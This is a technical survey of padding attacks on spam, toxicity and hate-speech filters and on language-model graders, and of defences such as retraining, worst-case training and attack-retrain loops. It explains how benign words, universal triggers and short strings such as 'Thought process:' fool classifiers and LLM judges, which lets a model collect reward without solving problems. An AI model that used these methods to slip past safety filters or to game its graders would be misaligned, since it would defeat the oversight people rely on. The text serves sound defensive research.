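Half of the test spam had no added words, so a filter that caught all of the unpadded spam and none of the padded spam would have a recall of 0.5. Naive Bayes had fallen to that level. Even after retraining with ten added words, logistic regression probably still missed about half of the padded messages.

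Adding 20 words in training helped further, and with 30 the attacker's added words began to make test messages easier to catch. Adding more than 50 had little further effect. The number of words added in training therefore does not have to match the number the attacker can add. Once the words on the list no longer have negative weights, adding more of them does not help the attacker.

A filter based on data compression recovered more easily. It classifies a message by checking whether a model built from spam or one built from legitimate mail compresses it better. Adding ten words to the training spam was enough to protect it against any number of words added in the test. By default, though, it read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message, and the attack added words at the end, so it may never have read some of them.

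In a more extreme test, the attacker knew the training data and the features. Jorgensen and colleagues added every benign word among the features to every spam message in the test, and recall fell below 0.06 for all three filters in the table. When they added the same words to all the training spam, every classifier except naive Bayes recovered completely. This test is easy to pass because the added words were in all of the spam and could identify it by themselves. Jorgensen and colleagues stress that the recovery depended on using the same words in training and testing, which nobody can guarantee in practice. They proposed judging parts of a message separately, partly to avoid frequent retraining.

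### Experiments on hate speech

Gröndahl and colleagues used retraining against two versions of their attack. The first added common English words, and the second added 10 to 50 words per post that were common in the non-hateful part of the training data. The second version did more damage, but it requires the attacker to know or guess that data. They describe retraining in connection with misspellings, where they add an altered copy of every training example, hateful or not, which doubles the training set. The table gives F1 scores on hate speech for the second attack.

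| Classifier | Training data | No attack | Attack | Attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | Racist or sexist tweets, and others | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | The same tweets | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Character-based logistic regression | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
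| Character-based neural network | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Hateful tweets, and all others | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Word-based logistic regression | Hateful, offensive and ordinary tweets | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Retraining almost fully restored the LSTM's performance, but it helped the classifier in the sixth row less and made the one in the last row worse. The classifiers in those two rows learned from the same 24,783 tweets: 1,430 hateful, 19,190 offensive but not hateful, and 4,163 neither. One dataset combined the last two groups into a single class, and the other kept them separate.

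Gröndahl and colleagues attribute both poor results to this imbalance. They expect retraining to link the appended words more strongly with the non-hateful class because it is much larger. This is plausible if the retraining padded tweets of every class, as their description of retraining on misspellings suggests. They did not test it, which they could have done by padding only the hateful tweets or giving them more weight. The three-class model had also lost only 0.05 to the attack, so it had little to gain from retraining. An operator should measure the damage an attack does before deciding to retrain.

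These scores measure only how well the retrained classifiers handled padded hate speech, so they do not show whether the classifiers still caught hateful posts without padding.

Retraining can work just as well for the language models that now serve as safety filters. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), training on several known families of misleading appended text cut the rate of missed harmful content from 69.4% to between 0.7% and 1.4%. The appended text in the test was new but came from the same families.

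### Retraining as a race

Lowd and Meek recommended frequent retraining as the remedy, but it works only if the operator can retrain before spammers find new benign words. They "assume (and hope!)" that this is possible, and add that the outcome depends on how common the attacks are and how quickly the operator gets labelled messages.

An operator who retrains on real padded spam knows which words the spammers are using, but has to wait until some of that spam has reached people's inboxes and somebody has labeled it. An operator who pads training messages in advance avoids this wait but has to guess which words spammers will add.

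Suppose the operator needs R days to collect messages, label them and retrain, and a spammer needs S days to find a new list after the old one stops working. Padded spam then gets through on R out of every R + S days. That is one day in eight if R is one and S is seven, or seven days in eight if R is seven and S is one.

Finding new words may not take long. In Lowd and Meek's simpler search, more than 60% of attempts found 100 benign words with fewer than 1,000 queries. They also ran searches for as many as 5,000 words, and a spammer with that many could use 1,000 and save the rest. If the saved words are still benign after the operator retrains, S is zero and the operator never catches up. Whether the operator can catch up therefore depends on whether retraining on one set of words also weakens others.

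The operator can slow an attacker's search for words. Lowd and Meek trained another maximum entropy filter with a stronger preference for small weights, and each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words and more queries, though at most three times as many. They expected an even stronger preference to make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to treat common words as neutral, which would deprive attackers of words they can easily guess are in somebody's vocabulary.

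Retraining on incoming spam also gives spammers some influence over the training data. Even if every label is correct, they can choose which words the next filter will associate with spam. In one experiment that Virus Bulletin reviews, the poisoned filter marked more legitimate messages as spam. The assumption that attackers cannot affect the training data is therefore hard to defend if the operator retrains automatically on whatever arrives.

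Filters need regular retraining even without such attacks. Martins da Cruz and Cormack, in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, found that filters performed worse as their training mail got older, and that spam and legitimate mail became outdated at different rates. Mixing samples of different ages could help, as long as the operator removed clues to when the messages were sent. An operator who adds benign words to old spam and trains on it alongside new legitimate mail needs to remove these clues too, or the filter may learn to separate old messages from new ones.

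Padding still defeats filters that learn mainly from text. *PhishSigma++* (2026) reports that such detectors, including the long-established SpamBayes, failed badly when text from benign emails made up much of a phishing message. Webb's 2008 dissertation, *Automatic identification and removal of low quality online information*, describes an arms race between spammers and filter operators. It suggests escaping this by giving unequal weight to evidence of spam and evidence of legitimate mail, or by using features outside the text, such as links. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) takes unequal weighting further with models in which no word can count as evidence that a message is legitimate, so spammers cannot make a message look more legitimate by adding words.

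## Testing retraining against words and attacks it did not see

Lowd and Meek tested their retrained filters with words from the same lists they had used in training. A real spammer could use other words, whole sentences or another language. Testing a filter on additions it has not seen shows how closely an attack has to resemble the training examples for retraining to protect against it.

### Four tests

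A developer can run four tests, each usually with an attack less like the training examples than the one before. All four should use harmful messages that were not in the filter's training data.

| Test | What the developer adds to the messages | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | Words from the training list | The filter no longer treats those words as benign |
| New words | Unused words from the same source | The filter has learned something about benign words of that sort |
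| New kind of insertion | Sentences instead of loose words, or text in another position or language | The protection does not depend on the exact form of the training additions |
| New search | Whatever a fresh search finds against the retrained filter | That search no longer finds additions that work |

For the new-word test, the developer can split a word list at random, train with one half and test with the other. The naive Bayes version of the toy filter would fail this test. Suppose the operator pads half of the spam with 100 words from a list of 1,000. As the previous section showed, "cheap pills now" then scores 2.60 with the four benign words from the list. But naive Bayes counts each word separately, so a benign word not on the list keeps its old weight. Four unlisted words with weights of -0.9, -0.8, -0.7 and -0.6 would lower the score to -0.20, the same as without retraining. Logistic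 regression can do better if retraining also raises the weight of "pills". A neural network can also treat a new word much like similar words it saw in training.

Changing the kind of text inserted can greatly change how well an attack works, even before any retraining. Berezin and colleagues needed 23 positive words to get a short hateful phrase past one detector, but a single positive sentence lowered that detector's score from 0.999 to 0.002. The sentences they used were at least 100 characters long, so this one may have contained nearly as many words, but the drop was far steeper than loose words had produced in most detectors. Words in other languages also worked. Nine Turkish words lowered a multilingual detector's score for an English phrase from 0.971 to 0.455, and nine Russian words lowered it to 0.369. Position mattered less, since words placed before the phrase were only slightly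 less effective than words placed after it.

The new-search test is the only one in which the attacker responds to the retrained filter, although an attacker who designs the search specifically to defeat the defence is even harder to withstand.

In every test, the developer should also run the attack on the original filter. If the attack does little damage there, a good score after retraining shows only that the attack was weak.

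### New words in every message

*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) tests an attack that copies stretches of inoffensive words from a comment and repeats them at the end. Because the added words come from the comment itself, a detector cannot learn to withstand the attack by memorising a fixed list.

They trained two detectors on comments padded in this way. One used BERT, and the other used a network they had designed to undo misspellings. The table gives recall of toxic text in two datasets.

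| Detector and dataset | No attack | Attack | Attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 0.914 | 0.882 | 0.904 |
| Misspelling network, Wikipedia comments | 0.894 | 0.810 | 0.882 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.721 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Misspelling network, tweets | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.683 |

On Wikipedia comments, both detectors recovered most of the lost recall, so they had learned to handle repeated text whatever words it contained. On tweets, retraining did not improve recall for either detector. The detectors had less to learn from on tweets, with 13,000 training examples against 159,000 for Wikipedia, and the tweet results are less precise because there were only 860 test examples.

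The attack was also mild, because it repeated whatever inoffensive words the comment contained instead of choosing the most benign ones. Kurita and colleagues doubted that retraining would hold up against a determined attacker. They argued that the defender needs to know the details of the attack, including the word list, which an attacker can easily change.

### From words to sentences and back

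Berezin and colleagues tested whether retraining a classifier on added words protects it against added sentences, and vice versa. They retrained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a dataset of toxic comments padded with either positive words or positive sentences. They attacked the original model with 50 words or 15 sentences, and tested each retrained model on both kinds of attack. The table gives F1 scores for toxic comments. The two approximate figures are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

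| Padding used in retraining | Attack with words | Attack with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Words | 0.82 | about 0.77 |
| Sentences | about 0.71 | 0.82 |

The original model had an F1 of 0.80 on unaltered comments, so the retrained models recovered completely from the kind of attack they had trained on. The model trained on added words also resisted added sentences well, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.68. It still missed about a third of the toxic comments, but its F1 was far above the original model's 0.44.

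Protection did not carry over in the other direction, and training on sentences made the model worse at handling the word attack. Under that attack, the retrained model had a recall of 0.93 but a precision of only 0.57, so 43 of every 100 comments it flagged were acceptable. Its F1 was lower than the original model's, which the word attack had barely affected.

The model may have learned to treat padding itself as a sign of toxicity. Berezin and colleagues padded only the toxic comments in some experiments and all comments in others, and they do not state which they did for these cross-tests. If they padded only the toxic comments in training but every comment in the test, the model would flag many acceptable comments, which would explain the high recall and low precision. Padding was easy to recognise, since a model in a separate experiment distinguished padded toxic comments from unpadded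 ones with an F1 of 0.99.

Berezin and colleagues do not report whether the test padding was new, so the scores of 0.82 may also come from a test that reused padding from training. They conclude that a defence has to account for both added words and added sentences, since neither model worked perfectly against the two.

### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Research on reading comprehension, in which a system answers questions about a paragraph, had already shown how narrow the effect of retraining can be. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to each paragraph that looked relevant to the question but did not change the correct answer. This lowered the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between a system's answer and the correct one, from 75% to 36% across sixteen published systems. When the attack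 could add ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four systems fell to 7%.

The task differs from filtering because the added sentence competes with the correct answer, whereas benign words offset or dilute the harmful ones. But in both, the system has to ignore added text that should not change its output.

Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs that contained their distracting sentences, and it then did well on new paragraphs with sentences of the same kind. They also changed the attack slightly, using other false answers and putting the sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. Wang and Bansal (2018) report in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* that the retrained system's F1 was more than 30% lower on this version. A system could do well on the original attack by ignoring the last sentence of every paragraph, or by rejecting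 a few familiar false answers, without getting any better at telling relevant sentences from irrelevant ones.

To remove these shortcuts, Wang and Bansal put the distracting sentences in different places in the training data and used a larger set of false answers. Paragraphs with distracting sentences made up 20% of both the original and the varied training sets, so any difference in the results came from the variety of the examples rather than their number. A system trained on the original set did poorly when the distracting sentence was not at the end. The system trained on the varied set improved substantially on every version of the attack they tested.

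The system also received information about relationships between words, such as which words are opposites. Varied training and this information together raised F1 under attack by 36.5%, while performance on ordinary questions stayed the same, so the figure overstates the effect of varied training alone. The tests varied the same things as the training, the position of the distracting sentence and the false answer, so they do not show how the system would handle a completely different kind of distraction.

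### Language models that grade answers

The same question now arises for language models that grade other models' answers. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. Passing an incorrect response resembles accepting a harmful message. Developers use these grades as rewards in training, so a model that learns to fool the grader can get rewards without solving any problems.

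Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language models used as graders often passed responses that contained no answer. An opening phrase such as "Thought process:" or even a single colon could be enough. GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time, passed up to 54% of these responses, depending on the phrase and the benchmark. The remedy was much the same as retraining on padded spam, although these phrases replaced the whole response instead of being inserted into it.

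Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier work. They sampled 20,000 of these, had a language model write a new solution for each, and kept only the solution's first sentence. These sentences typically described what the solution would do, such as finding two sets and then their intersection. The researchers labelled them all as incorrect, added them to the original 160,000, and trained a grader called Master-RM. They checked that none of the ten phrases and symbols in their test appeared among the new examples.

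The fairest comparison is with a grader that earlier researchers trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of empty responses that each grader wrongly passed, averaged over the ten test strings, with the highest percentage for any single string in brackets. The table uses the smaller of the two Master-RM versions, which has seven billion parameters.

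| Benchmark | Original examples only | Master-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR, general questions | 0.1 (0.5) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| NaturalReasoning, open-ended questions | 5.2 (11.5) | 0.7 (2.9) |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| MATH, harder school mathematics | 0.1 (0.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The extra examples helped, but most of the improvement came from the original ones. The base model wrongly passed an average of 12.6% of empty responses across the five benchmarks. Training on the original examples cut this to 1.1%, and adding the extra ones cut it to 0.1%. Part of the first drop may come from a difference in the instructions given to the graders. Four of the five benchmarks had almost no errors left for the extra examples to fix, so the evidence that they help on new datasets comes almost entirely from NaturalReasoning.

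On that benchmark, protection did carry over to a different kind of string. Although the extra training examples were whole sentences, the rate of wrong passes fell from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank space, from 11.0% to 2.9% for a colon, and from 10.9% to 2.0% for "Thought process:". The test also included the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, but these words hardly ever caused wrong passes in the grader trained only on the original examples, so they are weak evidence about protection across languages.

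Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, later found many more strings that get a pass. Some of these strings fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions when they replaced the response, but not when they came after a wrong answer.

### Attacks left out of training

Developers can also train a detector on several attacks and test it on one they have left out. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, did this with ToxicTrap, an attack that replaces words with synonyms or misspells them until a detector accepts the text. They started with a BERT model that sorts tweets into hateful, offensive and acceptable ones. They retrained some versions of it on tweets altered by ToxicTrap, and another on tweets altered by five other attacks. They then ran ToxicTrap on each retrained model, with two ways of choosing which words to change. One measures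 how much the score changes when each word is deleted, and the other measures the change when the word is replaced with a marker for an unknown word.

| Training | Attack success, deleting words | Attack success, masking words | F1 on unaltered tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tweets only | 71.5% | 72.2% | 0.73 |
| With tweets altered by the same attack | 22.0% | 11.2% | 0.74 |
| With tweets altered by five other attacks | 8.3% | 6.1% | 0.69 |

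The model that was not trained on ToxicTrap withstood it better than the models that were. The researchers repeated the search against each retrained model, so this result is stronger evidence than a test on a fixed set of altered tweets would be. The attack also had to change more words, about a third of those in a tweet on average with the second method, compared with about a fifth before retraining.

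This advantage may not come from the variety of attacks alone. Training on five attacks also used more altered tweets, and Bespalov and colleagues suggest that the five attacks shared underlying patterns with ToxicTrap. This training also lowered the model's average recall across the three classes from 0.71 to 0.64 on unaltered tweets. The success rates count only tweets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so they leave out the harmful tweets that it now missed without any attack.

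In their threat model, Chai and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that attackers know the details of the detector, while defenders do not know which attack is coming. Because there are too many possible attacks to train on all of them, they trained their system on three and held back a fourth. The three training attacks misspell words, replace them with synonyms, or reword passages with a language model. The fourth finds the parts of a text that most affect the verdict and alters them in several ways.

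On a dataset of Twitter rumours, the known attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time and the new one 13.2%. Much of this resistance came from other parts of the system, which combines five detectors and checks several rewritten versions of each text. When Chai and colleagues removed the training on attacked texts, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.7% under the known attacks and from 82.9% to 79.3% under the new one. Training therefore helped nearly as much against the new attack as against the known ones, but it added less than four percentage points in either case.

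Another of their experiments suggests that training on attacked texts gives limited protection by itself. With a single BERT detector, this training reduced the success rate of the most damaging attack from 75% to 63%. Averaging the detector's scores over rewritten versions of the text, without the training, reduced the rate to 32%.

ToxicTrap and the attacks in Chai and colleagues' tests mostly change or disguise the words that signal harm, and none simply adds benign words. A classifier's success against a new attack of this sort is therefore only indirect evidence of whether it would withstand new benign words.

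### Which kinds of variety carried over

Protection carried over most reliably when training had varied the same feature that the test changed. Reading systems trained on distracting sentences in several positions handled new positions, and toxicity detectors trained on several ways of altering words handled another way. Training on a single form of attack had less predictable effects. It helped when the attack changed from loose words to sentences or from opening sentences to punctuation. It failed when distracting sentences moved away from the end of a paragraph, and it did harm when the attack changed from sentences to loose words. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) describes a similar limit in search engines, where earlier classifiers for manipulated web passages worked only on the manipulations they were trained on.

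Retraining on many examples can still fail against new ones if most of the examples are of the same kind. Li and colleagues retrained a grader on 265 misleading strings that they sorted into nine kinds, two of which accounted for 230 of the strings. When they sampled the strings without regard to kind, the grader wrongly passed 32% of responses made from new strings, slightly more than the 30% it had passed before retraining. When they used the same strings but showed the grader each kind equally often, it wrongly passed 10%. Two other graders each wrongly passed fewer than 1% after retraining without this balancing.

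An operator who pads training spam with benign words should therefore vary the source, form and position of the additions, and keep the easiest kind to collect from dominating. Leaving one kind out of training lets the operator check whether the filter also withstands kinds it has not seen. For example, an operator could train with loose words and email signatures and test with paragraphs from news articles. A later filter can train on all three, but the operator would then need another unseen kind to test it.

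Some of the most important cases remain untested. Berezin and colleagues showed that foreign words can fool a detector, but did not test whether retraining in English helps against them. The experiments with added words and sentences used prepared additions and did not search again for text that the retrained detector would treat as benign. They therefore show only how well the detectors withstood an attacker who did not react to the retraining.

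## Training against the worst words an attacker could add

Retraining on padded messages protects a filter mainly against additions like those the operator included. In worst-case training, the operator searches at each step for the permitted words that would do the most damage to the current filter, and trains on messages padded with them. The operator still has to assume an insertion budget, but no longer has to guess which words an attacker will choose.

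### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest total loss, a measure of how wrong its scores are on the training messages. With a threshold of 0, logistic regression gives a harmful message with harm score s a loss of log(1 + e^-s), which is close to zero when s is high and grows as s falls. Worst-case training replaces the loss on each harmful message with the highest loss that any permitted addition could cause:

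minimum over models of [ Σ loss(x) for acceptable x + Σ max loss(x + w) for harmful x ]

The maximum covers every addition w of at most k words. Acceptable messages stay as they are, because their senders are not trying to get past the filter.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, use an objective of the same form but let the operator choose any model of the attacker. In their own model, the attacker weighs how acceptable a message looks against a penalty for changing it. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, consider it too conservative to assume that the attacker simply maximises the filter's loss. A spammer gains little by lowering the score of a message that already passes, but the attacker in the formula above still uses up the budget. However, an operator who trains against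 the maximum doesn't need to know what spammers care about.

### An exact solution for word weights

The maximum is easy to find for a filter that adds up the weights of the words present. The most damaging addition consists of the k absent words with the most negative weights, or all the absent words with negative weights if there are fewer than k. If D is the sum of the magnitudes of those weights, the score can fall from s to s - D and no further. The loss on a harmful message rises as its score falls, so

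max loss(x + w) = log(1 + e^-(s - D)).

Training on s - D covers every addition within the budget without generating padded messages. The table shows the calculation for "cheap pills now" in the toy filter.

| Budget | D | Worst score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.0 | -0.2 | 0.80 |

In ordinary training, this message barely affects the filter because its loss is already close to zero. When the attacker can add four benign words, the message's loss is more than ten times higher, and training changes the weights of those four words as well as those of its three original words.

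Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.1, one worst-case step on this message raises the bias and all seven word weights by 0.055 each, so the score under attack goes from -0.2 to 0.24 and the filter flags the padded message. An ordinary step raises only the bias and the weights of the three original words, by about 0.006 each, and leaves the score under attack at -0.18. Training on acceptable messages that contain "meeting" or "regards" then lowers the weights of those words, and training settles where the increases and decreases balance. For logistic regression the objective is still convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

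Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, had solved the mirror image of this problem, in which the attacker deletes up to K features from each example. The worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct verdict, so they subtracted those contributions during training. To give the problem to a standard solver, they replaced the sorting of weights with linear constraints. The same method works for insertion, where D is the smallest value that

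kz + Σ max(0, magnitude of weight - z)

takes for any z of at least 0, summed over the absent words with negative weights. With a budget of two in the toy filter, the minimum is at z = 0.7, which gives 1.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.7, as in the table.

In one test, Globerson and Roweis used artificial data in which a single feature carried much more weight than the other 19. As they deleted that feature from more of the test examples, the error rate of an ordinary support vector machine rose, while that of their classifier stayed roughly constant. Their method was slower to train, and in 2006 it was practical for about a thousand examples with a thousand features each.

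### Larger budgets and more even weights

A larger budget forces the negative weights towards zero. Suppose every benign word has the same weight, -v, and the words of the advertisement keep their weights. The filter still flags "cheap pills now" after k additions only if kv is less than 2.8. So v must be less than 0.7 for a budget of four, 0.28 for a budget of ten and 0.028 for a budget of 100. In the limit, the filter has no negative weights, and added words cannot lower a message's score.

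Smaller negative weights can make the filter block acceptable messages. The weakest message that the toy filter flags is "cheap" by itself, with a score of 0.5. If the filter must still flag that message after an attacker adds the four benign words, the magnitudes of their weights must total less than 0.5. An acceptable message containing "cheap", "meeting" and "minutes" would then score above 0, and the filter would block it. With the original weights, it scores -1.1.

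Spreading the same total weight over more words does less harm to the classification of acceptable messages. If eight benign words had weights of -0.375 each, instead of four with weights totalling -3.0, a spammer would have to add all eight to get "cheap pills now" accepted. An acceptable message containing all eight would still get the full -3.0, but one with only four of them would get -1.5. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading weight this way over both benign words and words that signal spam.

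*Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) describes a method that trains several linear filters on the same messages, hiding a different random selection of words from each, and averages their weights. If "meeting" and "minutes" usually occur together, an ordinary filter may put most of the weight on "meeting". A filter trained without "meeting" has to rely on "minutes", so the average gives weight to both. The method adds work only during training, because the result is a single list of weights. Biggio and colleagues note that the argument for this method is based on intuition and some experiments, and that more even weights may make a filter less accurate on unaltered messages.

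Penalizing large weights also spreads them out, because the usual penalty is proportional to the square of each weight. One weight of -0.8 contributes 0.64 to the sum of squares, while two weights of -0.4 together contribute 0.32. Lowd and Meek made this penalty ten times as strong, which forced attackers to add 60% to 100% more words, but their maximum entropy filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. The penalty also shrinks the positive weights, which the filter needs to catch spam, whereas D depends only on the weights that an attacker can use.

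Penalising the largest weight instead may work better against an attacker who can add at most k words, because if no weight has a magnitude above M, those words lower the score by at most kM. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* argues more generally that the right penalty for a linear classifier depends on the kind of attack. Li and Vorobeychik compared a support vector machine that penalised its largest weight with one trained directly against an attacker who could change words within a budget. The directly trained one did significantly better under that attack, so a well-chosen penalty does not fully replace an explicit model of the attacker.

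### Searching for additions to a neural classifier

A neural classifier has no fixed word weights, so sorting words by weight can't find the worst ones to add. Trying every addition is impossible even when the attacker can add only a few words. Three words can go into a 20-word text in 1,771 arrangements, and each can be any word in a 30,000-word vocabulary, which makes about 4.8 × 10^16 padded texts. Checking them at a million texts per second would take about 1,500 years, and training would have to repeat the search for every harmful message at every step.

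Researchers therefore use the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to estimate the effect of replacing one character or word with another. The model's input has a slot for every item in the vocabulary at every position, with a 1 for the item that is there and a 0 for the rest. The estimated change in loss from replacing item a with item b at some position is

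(gradient for b) - (gradient for a).

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every replacement at every position. To choose several changes, the method uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts after each change and builds on them. If the search keeps ten texts and makes three changes to a 20-word text, it needs about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Calculating the exact loss for every replacement from a 30,000-word vocabulary would take about 18 million forward passes.

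The operator can use the same estimate to choose words to add, by inserting a neutral placeholder such as "the" and then looking for the most damaging replacement. The search can miss the most damaging word because the estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, and the replacement may be very different from the placeholder.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single sequence of words that would mislead a model on almost any input. Their search starts with "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. It averages the gradients over the batch and uses them to replace the words one at a time, making the wrong class more likely. It then continues replacing words with new batches until the sequence stops changing.

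They tested the method on a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and excluded opinion words from the text they added. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews reduced accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Adding a single word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and adding ten reduced it to 13%.

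Triggers can also work on models that the attacker has never seen. In another task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words using two such models and tried them on a third. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding "nobody" to it reduced accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less in all three models. The strongest triggers for this task were words associated with the wrong answer in the training data, much as benign words are associated with acceptable text.

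An operator can get many training examples from one search for a trigger, since the same addition works on many messages. But one sequence used on every message can do no more damage in total than the best addition chosen separately for each, so a filter that withstands triggers may still fail against an attacker who adapts the padding to the message. In the deletion problem, Globerson and Roweis found that the training problem was harder to solve exactly for the weaker attacker, who has to delete the same features from every example.

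Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, alternated between searching for triggers and retraining a film review classifier on them. The triggers pushed negative reviews towards a positive verdict. After 100 rounds, which took about two hours, accuracy under attack had risen from 3% to 49%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews from 82% to 84%. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, they allowed words of praise, and their triggers included "wondrously radiant vitality". A review that begins with such a phrase is arguably no longer plainly negative, so some of the remaining errors may be weak evidence about the effect of benign words.

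### Shifting word embeddings

Some developers shift each word's embedding slightly in the direction that increases the loss most and train on the result, which avoids a search for words. This is fast because embeddings, unlike words, can change continuously.

A small shift does not represent an added word, though. It keeps each existing word close to its original meaning, while an attacker can add a word from anywhere in the vocabulary. In the toy filter, a comparable method would let each word's weight change by a small amount, such as 0.1. The score of "cheap pills now" could then fall by at most 0.3, which is half the effect of adding "regards", the weakest of the four benign words. In a neural network, added words also move the others to new positions and take a share of the attention, while shifting the existing embeddings leaves the number of words and their positions unchanged.

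Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. They trained versions on shifted embeddings, on random character changes, and on character changes chosen with the gradient. The table shows how often their strongest attack succeeded against each version.

| Training | Error on unaltered articles | Attack success |
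|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 98.2% |
| Shifted character embeddings | 8.0% | 87.4% |
| Random character changes | 8.6% | 95.6% |
| Character changes chosen with the gradient | 7.7% | 69.3% |

Training on real text with well-chosen changes helped most, and it also made the network slightly more accurate on unaltered articles. The attack replaced characters instead of adding words, so the figures are only indirect evidence about insertion. If anything, training on embedding shifts should work less well against insertion, because adding words, unlike replacing characters, changes the length of the text.

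Even the best version failed on more than two thirds of the attacked articles. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference between the training and test attacks. To save time, the training attack calculated the gradient once and made all its changes together. The test attack recalculated the gradient after each change and compared several alternatives.

### Attacking and retraining until nothing new turns up

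Searching at every training step is expensive, and some learning methods, such as naive Bayes, do not train in small steps. Li and colleagues proposed a loop that works with any learning method and any attack:

1. Train the filter on the original messages.
2. Attack every harmful training message, using the current filter.
3. Add each attacked message that is not already in the training data, label it harmful, and keep everything added earlier.
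4. Train again, and repeat until the attack produces nothing new.

The loop must end if the number of possible messages is finite. In their experiments it usually took 5 to 20 rounds. Keeping the earlier messages matters because words that spammers stop using can become benign again, as they did in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation.

When the loop ends, the final training loss gives a guarantee:

lowest possible loss under attack ≤ final filter's loss under attack ≤ final training loss

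The loss under attack is the total loss on the original training data after the attack has changed the harmful messages. The first inequality holds by definition. The second holds because the attack produced no new messages, so every message it would now produce is already in the training data. The training loss includes the loss on those messages plus the loss on any others added earlier, which cannot be negative. A low training loss therefore shows that the filter handles this attack on these messages.

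The guarantee holds only if the loop runs until the attack finds nothing new, rather than for a fixed number of rounds. The operator must not remove added messages or reduce their weight, even to restore the original balance between spam and legitimate mail. The attack must always give the same result for a given message and filter, and real attackers must not find better additions than it does. The guarantee covers only the training messages, so performance on new ones needs a separate test. Arockiaraj and colleagues stopped after 100 rounds and got their best result by leaving out the unaltered reviews, so the guarantee does not apply to their classifier.

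A second version of the bound allows for a search that sometimes misses the best attack. It adds an allowance to the count of mistakes, based on how often the search misses. With 1,000 harmful training messages and a search that misses 1% of the time, the allowance is about 19 mistakes, and the bound holds with 95% probability. Li and colleagues used a search that changes one feature at a time and restarts from random points. Its miss rate fell quickly as they added restarts.

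They tested the loop on email from the energy company Enron and compared it with an exact method that optimises the filter and the attacks together. With 30 word features, the loop did nearly as well under attack as the exact method, and an ordinary support vector machine did much worse. The exact method could not handle many more than 30 features, while the loop worked with thousands. Retraining did not noticeably reduce performance on unaltered messages. The attacker in these tests could remove words as well as add them, so the results do not show how well the loop works against insertion alone.

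In their later paper, Li and Vorobeychik also tested the loop against attackers who behaved differently from the one used in training, and they report that the filters remained considerably robust to several of these mismatches. This is encouraging for an operator who has misjudged what spammers care about, but training still needs a good search, since a spammer with the expected aims may be better at achieving them than the attacker used in training.

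### False confidence from a weak search

Suppose an operator tests the toy filter by adding four random words from a list of 1,000, of which the filter recognizes only "meeting", "attached", "minutes" and "regards". Only one of about 41 billion possible selections gets "cheap pills now" accepted. A thousand random attempts would almost certainly all fail, and the operator might conclude that the filter withstands four added words, even though an attacker could find the successful selection immediately by sorting the weights.

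Using a weak search in training causes the same problem. An attack that always returned the message unchanged would end the loop after one round, and the bound would hold only for an attacker who does nothing. A loop that ends quickly is therefore not evidence of a strong filter. The training loss can be very low even when a better search would still find additions that work. In the experiment on news articles, the gradient-based attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time against a network trained on random character changes.

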